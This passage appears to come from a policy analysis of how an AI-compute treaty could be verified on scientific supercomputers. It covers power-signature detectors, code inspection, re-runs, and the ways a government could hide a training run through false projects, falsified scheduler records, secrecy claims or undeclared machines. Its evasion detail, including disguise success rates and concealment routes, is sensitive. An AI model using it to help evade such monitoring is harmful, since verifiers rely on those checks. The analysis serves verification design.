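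Re-running the declared work to measure its energy use would reduce the limit on hidden work to 34%. The verifier would need to know the chip's clock speed, and no method for checking it is ready to deploy. With further assumptions about the type of hidden work and the chip's idle power, the limit falls to 5.9%. Frontier could perform about 4.5×10²⁶ operations a year at its full 16-bit peak, so if the same percentage applied there, hidden work could reach 2.7×10²⁵ operations a year, 27 times the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP for new models. An A100 is a poor stand-in for Frontier's AMD chips, but with a gap that wide, energy totals are unlikely to be enough to enforce the draft's limit.

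### Telling training from other work

The pattern of a job's power use over time contains more information than the total. Training repeats a cycle of calculating, exchanging results between chips and updating the model, and several 2026 studies use this cycle to recognize training. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, such as power, temperature and memory use, sampled once a second. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used a current probe clamped around a chip's power cables, so it didn't rely on the chip's own readings. Both studies trained a classifier on labeled examples.

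In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded only permitted work and built a monitor that raises an alarm at anything else, so it needs no examples of cheating. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* studies a meter on a whole facility instead of a single chip, but uses simulated data.

| Study | What it measured | Result for undisguised training | Non-AI work |
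|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on 9 Nvidia models, up to 8 chips at a time | 98.2% of samples classified correctly; 3.06% false positives | 185 runs, 65 of them scientific |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 930 five-second recordings of one H200 | 97% classified correctly | An idle chip and 24 small test programs |
| Kimpson | 23.4 hours of one H200, with one small language model | At least 99.9% of training samples flagged; one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work | Almost constant alarm |
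| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power of a data center | At least 96% of runs detected, with 1% false alarms | Training-like loads nearly always flagged |

All of these studies also tested the detectors on disguised training. The detectors caught most disguises, including many that were new to them. In Rahman and Tajdari's study, detection fell to 43% on the hardest disguise. In Gargiulo and Kulp's, it fell to between 48% and 88%, but an extra rule raised it to at least 98%. In the simulated data center, the most effective disguise escaped a full day of observation in 13% of runs. Nearly all of those runs would have escaped that test however long the verifier watched. The sampling formula does not account for this kind of repeated failure.

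Disguises usually make a job less efficient, though. The ones in Gargiulo and Kulp's study reduced training speed by 28% to 69%. The most effective one in the simulation needed 93% more computing to produce an equally good model. On Frontier, that would increase a run from 520,000 node-hours to about a million, and the verifier would need about half as many draws to hit it.

### From one chip to thousands of nodes

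These results are impressive for AI data centers with a few known kinds of work, but checking jobs on a scientific supercomputer is much harder. Rahman and Tajdari's 65 scientific runs included standard exercises such as Fourier transforms and simulations of bodies attracting each other. Gargiulo and Kulp's non-AI programs each repeated a single operation, such as sorting numbers or multiplying matrices. Neither collection resembles a full climate or fusion code running on 2,000 nodes, so nobody knows what the 3.06% false-positive rate would become on Frontier.

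One reason to expect it to rise is that many simulations, like training, alternate between calculating and exchanging data, once per time step. The simulated training runs repeated their cycle between 0.5 and 1.5 times a second. A fluid-dynamics code that needs 1.5 seconds per step, like the invented one in the desk check, would repeat its cycle 0.67 times a second, which is within that range. When Kimpson and colleagues tested five loads that weren't real training but had a similar rhythm, their classifiers flagged each of them in at least 97% of cases.

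The facility-level simulation also assumes that one training run accounts for 90% of the peak power the meter measures. A year-long run of 10²⁴ FLOP would occupy only 0.6% of Frontier's nodes, so a meter on the building's supply would be unlikely to detect it, though a meter on each cabinet would be more likely to.

Kimpson's approach doesn't have to recognize training, but someone has to record every permitted workload first. He had three, which were two stages of serving a language model and an idle chip. Oak Ridge has hundreds of projects, and many of them probably use several codes at several problem sizes. Recordings also go out of date. In an exploratory test, the monitor used a short recording from one day and flagged 29% of samples of the same work on other days.

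A missing recording is a nuisance, but it is easy to notice. When Kimpson left the idle chip out of the recordings, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the idle time. Contaminated recordings are more dangerous, because if training takes place while the verifier is recording, the monitor can learn to treat it as normal and raise no alarm. Inspectors would have to witness the recordings and regularly run some training themselves to confirm that the monitor still raises an alarm.

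An alarm rate that sounds low for one chip can produce many alarms across a large machine. Frontier has 37,632 accelerators. If each had a monitor that raised one alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive about 4,300 alarms an hour. The monitors could be combined or made less sensitive, but nobody has tested how much that would reduce detection.

The hardware is different too. All the measurements come from Nvidia chips, while Frontier and LUMI use AMD's and Aurora uses Intel's. Classifiers can also fail on new recordings from the same model of chip. Kimpson applied two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp had published to his own recordings, which came from the same type of H200. One classifier labeled all of a permitted kind of inference as training. The other mostly accepted that work but completely missed one of the hidden training runs.

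Scher and Thiergart expected in 2024 that identifying the type of work from power use would be difficult if a determined state tried to evade detection. They were more hopeful about limiting the network between groups of chips, so that the chips could serve a model but not train one together efficiently. That won't work on a supercomputer, because large simulations also need the fast network. They also noted that temporary access to the code might make classification feasible by giving the verifier correctly labeled examples. Most open-science teams could grant that access.

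### Reading the code and inputs

For most open projects, it seems better to inspect the work openly, as Baker and colleagues suggest for non-sensitive work, than to infer it from power measurements. An inspector would ask the team for the source code, the input files and some of the output, and review them with someone who knows the field. Measurements would help inspectors choose which jobs to examine.

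The inspector first has to establish that the source code being inspected is the code that ran. If the facility's log includes a hash of the program file, the inspector can build the program from the source and compare the hashes. They may not match, since small differences in compilers can change the file, but the team should be able to explain a mismatch. Many groups publish their codes, in which case the inspector only has to read what the team changed.

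The inspector should examine the input files as closely as the code. They set the size of the problem, the number of steps and the physical conditions, so the inspector can check whether the job should have needed its nodes and hours. Baker and colleagues warn that code written to deceive might load precomputed answers. It might also include calculations whose results nobody uses, which would make the declared work appear to need more computing than it did. They suggest having an AI model read the code for signs of either. They also consider formal verification, a mathematical proof of how a program behaves, but expect it to severely restrict how people write the code. An AI reader is far more realistic for a large simulation code developed over decades.

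Reading works less well for the company projects and export-controlled codes that need restricted access. For those, the verifier could ask for the checks to run on a computer that both sides have secured, or rely on logs and power data instead.

### Re-running part of a job

The strongest test is to repeat some of the work. For a simulation, Baker and colleagues suggest choosing two consecutive checkpoints at random, rerunning the program from the earlier one and checking whether it reaches the later one. For a program that processes many separate items, such as possible drug molecules, the verifier can reprocess a random selection of them.

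Repeating part of a large simulation takes a lot of computing time. If a job on 4,000 nodes saves a checkpoint every hour, repeating one interval takes 4,000 node-hours. Doing that for 475 sampled jobs would use 1.9 million node-hours, or 2.3% of what Frontier can provide in a year. Repeating 30 of them would take 120,000 node-hours, which is more reasonable, and the verifier could choose jobs that other evidence had left in doubt.

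It's also unclear where the re-runs would take place. Scher and Thiergart call for a data center that all parties trust, but say this would be hard to achieve. A trusted center with 4,000 suitable nodes would itself be a leading supercomputer. The verifier might have to use Frontier, under supervision, and accept that the operator's claims were being checked on its own hardware. If the code is open, inspectors could at least run a smaller version of the problem on their own computers.

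Re-running an honestly declared job may not reproduce its results exactly. When thousands of chips add up numbers, the order of addition can vary, which can change the rounding. In a simulation of a chaotic system such as turbulence, these tiny differences grow until the two results no longer look alike. Baker and colleagues propose either controlling the sources of variation or modeling them statistically. The inspector could compare the results closely over a short interval, or compare averages such as the total energy of the flow over a longer one.

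The time a re-run takes matters as much as its result. Suppose the records show an hour between one checkpoint and the next, but the re-run takes 30 minutes on the same number of nodes. The declared science was real, but half of the recorded time is unexplained. Slow file storage or a congested network might account for it, and the facility should be able to tell which from its logs.

Re-running randomly chosen jobs would not catch some forms of misreporting. A team could submit the same calculation twice under different names, and each copy would pass. The records could also join pieces of unrelated work into one apparent project. Each piece would pass, and the mismatch would appear only at the few places where the pieces meet, which a small sample would probably miss. For this second problem, Baker and colleagues recommend running tests that take little compute on every segment. At a supercomputer,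 the facility could hash each checkpoint as a job wrote it, and software could confirm that the next job in the series had started from the same file. Comparing the hashes across all projects would also expose exact copies.

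## What a government could hide

Most of these checks start from the operator's records, and they work best when the operator wants to catch cheating. A government under suspicion may own the machine, employ the operator, help choose the reviewers and store the logs. It could give prohibited work a false scientific purpose, alter the records, use national-security secrecy to conceal the work, or use a machine it never declared. Each deception would defeat different checks and require a different number of people to keep quiet. The headcounts below are guesses, because there is no well-known case of a government hiding a training run on a scientific machine.

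### A false purpose with real scientists

Suppose a government asks a respected climate scientist to apply for 1,000,000 node-hours on Frontier. The scientist's team publishes real research that needs only 480,000 node-hours. Engineers on the team use the other 520,000 for a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP.

Peer review would not catch this, because the reviewers would see a good project from a credible team. The node-hour account would also balance, since every hour is charged to a project. Random sampling could still find the training run, with about a 95% chance of hitting it in four draws from this project's hours. But the verifier would need a reason to sample this project, or would have to sample the whole machine.

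The team could even prepare for a re-run by keeping a private version of its climate code that is twice as fast as the version it shows inspectors. A job could then finish an hour's worth of declared simulation in 30 minutes and use the other 30 for training. An inspector who re-ran the slow version would get the right answer in the expected hour. To catch this, the inspector would need evidence from the original job, such as readings from a power meter that the operator doesn't control.

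Perhaps five people would have to cooperate: the lead scientist, two or three engineers and the official who gave the order. The rest of the team would not have to know, although anyone who looked through the project's job list might wonder about the unfamiliar jobs. That risk is greater if some team members work at foreign universities. A verifier should therefore pay most attention to large projects whose whole team works for the government.

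### Altered records

A government could also skip the cover project and have the operator falsify the records. A year-long run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs about 59 Frontier nodes, which the scheduler's records could show as idle. The nightly hash would not expose this, because the entries would already be false before they were hashed, and sampling recorded jobs would miss the training run because it would have no job record.

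Power meters are the best way to detect this deception, provided the verifier owns them. If a hidden run had used 520,000 of Frontier's 11.2 million idle or unexplained node-hours in 2024, it would have made up 4.6% of them. A verifier who took about 63 random meter readings from supposedly idle nodes would have a 95% chance of finding at least one node under heavy load. For a very efficient run of 280,000 node-hours, the verifier would need about 118 readings. Software could check that many in seconds, so the verifier might as well check every idle period.

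The operator might instead invent jobs and charge them to real projects. Spread over 100 projects, the 520,000 node-hours would come to 5,200 each, or about 1% of a typical small INCITE award, which few scientists would notice. But if the verifier sent each foreign team the list of jobs charged to its project, the team could check the list against its own files and spot a job it hadn't run. A careful government would therefore charge the false jobs only to projects led by its own laboratories, and the verifier would again have to rely on the meters.

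This deception probably needs 10 to 15 people, including the scheduler's administrators, whoever manages the sensor data, a senior manager and the training team. Other staff might discover it by accident, for example if a technician replaced a failed accelerator in a node that had supposedly been idle for months.

### Secret work on an open machine

A government may admit that some of a machine's work is secret and refuse to describe it. The best-documented dispute of this kind concerns China. Exporters need a license to send American technology to foreign organizations on the United States' Entity List. The Commerce Department added Chinese supercomputing organizations to the list in three rounds and gave its reasons in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015), *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (2019) and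 *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021).

| Year | Organizations added | Stated grounds | License policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | National centers in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin; National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) | NUDT used American parts in the Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2 supercomputers, "believed to be used in nuclear explosive activities" | Case by case |
| 2019 | Sugon, three chip companies linked to it, and the Wuxi Jiangnan Institute | Sugon had publicly acknowledged military customers; a military research institute owns the Jiangnan Institute | Presumption of denial |
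| 2021 | National centers in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou; three chip organizations | Support for military actors, military modernization "and/or" weapons of mass destruction | Presumption of denial |

The 2019 round targeted organizations that develop supercomputers and chips, while the other two included centers that run the machines. The seven listed centers are half of the 14 national supercomputing centers China had by the end of 2023, according to *Research on Trends in U.S. Department of Energy Major Scientific Infrastructure* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2024).

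These notices are weak evidence about any one center. A committee of officials from several departments adds organizations by majority vote, and needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that an organization is involved in activities contrary to American interests, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. The committee must base that belief on specific facts, but the notices contain few. In 2021 the Bureau of Industry and Security gave one collective reason for all seven organizations, so a reader can't tell whether it suspected the Shenzhen center of weapons work or of something much less serious. The claim about Sugon is easier to check because it refers to the company's own public statements. None of the notices gives the share of machine time that went to military work.

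China rejected the accusations. After the 2021 round of sanctions, the foreign ministry spokesman Zhao Lijian accused Washington of using false security warnings to "maliciously suppress" Chinese industry, according to the Associated Press's *China criticizes US sanctions expanding to cover computer makers* (2021). He said the sanctions would only make China more determined to develop its own technology. CGTN (2021), a Chinese state broadcaster, quotes another spokesman who complained the previous December that American measures interfered with normal scientific exchange. China had retaliated in August 2015 by requiring export licenses for its own supercomputer hardware, citing unspecified national security concerns, according to Sovereign Data's *High performance computing* (2015). In the quoted remarks, neither spokesman addressed how the centers divide their time.

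Press accounts of the centers name some customers but give no hours by project. China Daily describes work for the appliance maker Midea and for a Hong Kong university's research institute, apparently at the Guangzhou center. The Tianjin center has more than 6,000 clients. *A hacker has allegedly breached one of China's supercomputers* (Yee, CNN, 2026) describes an anonymous group selling data it claimed to have stolen from the Tianjin center. The samples appeared to include documents marked "secret" and renderings of bombs and missiles. The group also advertised research in bioinformatics and fusion. CNN couldn't verify where the data came from, but several experts who examined it thought it was genuine. If the data is genuine, defense and civilian users probably shared the center's machines.

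The American allegations, even if all true, would not show a violation of an AI agreement. Simulating a nuclear explosion or the airflow around a missile does not train an AI model, and the draft agreement would allow it. But a government has a legitimate reason to keep such work secret, and from outside, a secret simulation can look much like a secret training run. The United States could use the same excuse, since the department that owns Frontier is also responsible for the country's nuclear weapons.

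The verifier could measure how many node-hours the secret work used, and its own sensors might recognize undisguised training. But it couldn't read the code, re-run the jobs or wait for a paper. Confining the work to a fixed set of nodes would limit the risk, but the set would have to be very small, because 32 Frontier nodes running at 65% of peak could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in a year. A weapons laboratory would have little use for so few nodes. Moving the secret simulations to a machine without AI accelerators would be more practical, if the codes can run on one.

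Hundreds of people might know about the secret work without any of them reporting it. They would have promised to keep it secret and could be prosecuted for talking, and most would consider it legitimate. Only the few people who ran the training would need to know that it broke the agreement.

### Machines nobody declared

Allocation records can't help with a machine that the government leaves out of its declaration. Nuclear inspectors faced the same problem in Iraq, which had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA regularly inspected declared nuclear material at the Tuwaitha research center near Baghdad. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were secretly working on uranium enrichment in other buildings at the center, and the government was building larger enrichment plants elsewhere. The inspectors' accounts of the declared material did not reveal this work. They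 uncovered the program only after Iraq had lost the war and the United Nations Security Council had given them far wider access.

In 1997 the IAEA adopted a model for an additional agreement with each state. States that accept it must declare much more, including every building on a nuclear site and some research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit those buildings at short notice and sample surfaces for traces of undeclared work.

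Like nuclear agreements, an AI agreement could let inspectors enter other buildings at a declared site. If Oak Ridge declared Frontier, inspectors could ask to see any room on the campus with enough power and cooling for a few dozen accelerators. They couldn't use surface samples to find undeclared work, though, because computation leaves no residue. A government could also avoid these inspections by putting the machine in another city.

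The machine could be quite small. Running at 35% of peak performance, 92 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, and they would fit in 12 ordinary AI servers. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000, so 92 would cost just under $3 million. Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellites reliable for finding data centers above 10 megawatts. That is enough to power about 10,000 H100s, which could finish the same run in a little over three days. The 92 chips would use less than a hundredth of that power, and their building would look like any other from above.

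Purchase records are more promising than satellites, but they have gaps. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Another 1.1 million are in China with no specific owner identified, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Most of these chips are presumably in ordinary commercial use. Koopmanschap and Barten expect tracking to work well for new chips, because few factories can make them, which leaves existing chips as the main problem. Their analysis excludes general-purpose processors, which some supercomputers use instead of accelerators.

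Buyers can evade export controls with little effort. After the United States listed NUDT in 2015, the university bought goods under the name Hunan Guofang Keji University and used four addresses that weren't on the list, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. The alias barely hid the buyer, since "Guofang keji" is Chinese for "national defense technology".

A small undeclared machine might need only a dozen people to buy, install and use it. They wouldn't have to share a scheduler with hundreds of foreign users or explain their work to a review panel, so a government with spare chips would have little reason to risk cheating on Frontier. It might do so if inspectors had already found most of its chips, or if it needed a much larger run than a few servers could manage.

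### Witnesses outside the government

Open programs make a large deception harder. INCITE's projects have members at universities around the world, and the foreign members of its review panels remember what they approved. If Oak Ridge took half of Frontier for a secret run, hundreds of teams would notice the longer queue, and some would complain to their own governments.

Joint ownership is a stronger protection. LUMI's partner countries all expect their share of hours, so a Finnish government that used the whole machine for a week would have to explain the loss to them. They would be much less likely to notice if it spread the same run over a year, at 2% of capacity. A user can see how long jobs wait, but generally can't see what other projects compute.

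China would be most reassured if the witnesses were Chinese, but the American leadership centers have very few Chinese users. Dong and colleagues, in the Chinese Academy of Sciences' bulletin, counted 46 instances of Chinese use at the Argonne computing facility and 44 at Oak Ridge's in fiscal years 2015 to 2022. The figures for Britain were 236 and 211. Chinese use of all the Energy Department's research facilities fell from 1,813 instances in 2018 to 950 in 2022.

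The pandemic and security reviews of foreign users may explain part of that fall, but the Entity List also contributed. The Beijing High Pressure Science Research Center used the department's facilities 469 times in 2018. The United States added the center to the list in 2020, and by 2022 its use had dropped to zero. The center mainly used an X-ray source, but the rules for foreign users of supercomputers are similar. Whatever else the sanctions achieve, they remove foreign users whom an AI agreement would need as witnesses.

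Staff could be better placed than users to notice a deception. Baker and colleagues count whistleblower programs and interviews among their six layers of verification, and consider them among the quickest to set up because they need no new technology. Their effectiveness depends on how many accomplices the government needs, how loyal they are and how well they lie. Suppose *m* people know about a violation and each has a probability *q* of reporting it within a year. If they act independently, then

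chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − *q*)ᵐ

| People who know | Each has a 2% chance of reporting | Each has a 0.2% chance of reporting |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 1% |
| 15 | 26% | 3% |
| 200 | 98% | 33% |

The probabilities are invented, but they show why the size of the conspiracy matters. At either rate, the five people behind a false climate project would probably keep their secret. A report would become more likely than not only if each person had more than about a 13% chance of talking. The formula probably overstates the chance of a report, because a government would choose loyal people and threaten all of them with the same punishment. Other governments badly underestimated Iraq's nuclear program before the 1991 Gulf War, even though thousands of people worked on it.

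An agreement could raise *q* by giving staff a private way to reach the verifier and offering them and their families protection abroad. Baker and colleagues recommend keeping these programs narrow and confidential, so that employees report violations to the verifier without publishing state secrets. Inspectors could also interview former staff and visiting researchers who have returned home, since the government has less power over them. A sudden refusal to allow any interviews would be informative too. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, and that nuclear inspectors may presume that a refusal conceals a violation.

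Measurements, such as those from network taps, don't depend on anyone's courage. Cankaya and colleagues designed their taps so that the operator and the verifier never have to trust the same processor. Passive splitters in the optical cables let the operator see everything that goes to the verifier, and prevent the operator from interfering with the verifier's copy. The team expects a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

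The building would still need guards, because the design assumes that all data passes through the tapped cables, and a government employee could carry a finished model out on a drive. The government could also leave the model where it is and use it there. If it controls the building, it could run an extra cable around the power meters, so inspectors would need to check the wiring when they installed the meters and return without much notice. The alleged Tianjin theft suggests that an operator's own network monitoring would be a poor substitute for outside checks. The hacker claimed to have copied out 10 petabytes over about six months, apparently without anyone noticing. That is more than ten thousand times the size of a 400-billion-parameter model.

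### Countries without open programs

A machine that admits no foreigners and publishes little has few of these witnesses. El Capitan has no foreign users to complain about the queue, and its staff are legally bound to secrecy. The same may be true of parts of the Chinese centers. A complete set of proposals and job records from such a machine would still be useful, but the government would have written all of it, so the verifier would have to rely on meters, inspectors and intelligence agencies.

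An agreement that eased inspections in return for allocation records would favor countries that already have open programs. The United States could offer twenty years of INCITE proposals and expect lighter inspections at Oak Ridge. China might have to separate defense work from civilian work at centers that may now combine them, or accept more sensors. It could reasonably object that American sanctions had made this separation harder by limiting its access to chips for a second machine, and that Frontier's openness is no evidence of how El Capitan is used. A fair agreement would ease inspections only for the individual machines the records cover, not for a whole country.

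Some Chinese facilities already keep comparable records. One is 地球系统数值模拟装置, a Beijing facility for simulating the Earth's climate and environment, which is not one of the seven listed centers. It publishes a guide for applicants with requirements similar to INCITE's. Applicants describe the background, the planned experiments, the expected results, and the hours, software and data they need.

| | INCITE | Beijing facility |
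|---|---|---|
| Calls for proposals | One a year | Usually two a year |
| Size of an award | Usually 500,000 to 2 million node-hours | Up to 500,000 accelerator-hours for ordinary projects and 1.5 million for major ones |
| Review | Outside panels and facility staff | Facility staff, then experts, then facility staff again |
| Urgent work | Handled by other programs | Accepted all year; hours negotiated |
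| Results | Regular reports and a final report | Papers, patents and awards |

Awards at the Beijing facility are small enough to make a prohibited run difficult. To reach 10²⁴ FLOP within 1.5 million accelerator-hours, each chip would need to sustain about 185 teraFLOP per second, while a Frontier accelerator sustains about 134 at 35% of its peak. Reaching the 10²³ limit on further training of existing models would require only a tenth of that speed. The urgent track is a bigger gap because it has no published maximum. A verifier would also want to know who the experts are and whether any work outside the government.

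China also has national rules on sharing publicly funded research facilities, *国家重大科研基础设施和大型科研仪器开放共享管理办法*. In principle, these facilities must be open to outside universities, companies and individuals unless another law provides otherwise. Supercomputers may well fall under these rules, but the exception could allow secret work.

A center that sells computing time could supply invoices instead of proposals. If the Tianjin center charges its 6,000 clients, each sale should appear in both the center's accounts and the client's. A verifier could ask a random sample of clients what they had bought and compare the answers with the job records. An invoice contains less about the science than a 15-page proposal, but a company outside the center's control also holds a copy. Free academic programs have no such outside record, so a commercial center could be easier to check than Frontier in this respect.

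If a machine has no foreign users, proposals or honest customers to provide evidence, the agreement could require physical evidence from the start, collected by a meter on every cabinet and inspectors living nearby. The United States and China might also each set aside 1% of the time on a leading civilian machine for the other's scientists, who could act as witnesses. On Frontier that would be about 820,000 node-hours a year, enough for one or two large projects. Both countries would first have to relax their export and security rules, and the scientists would still see only their own jobs and the length of the queue.
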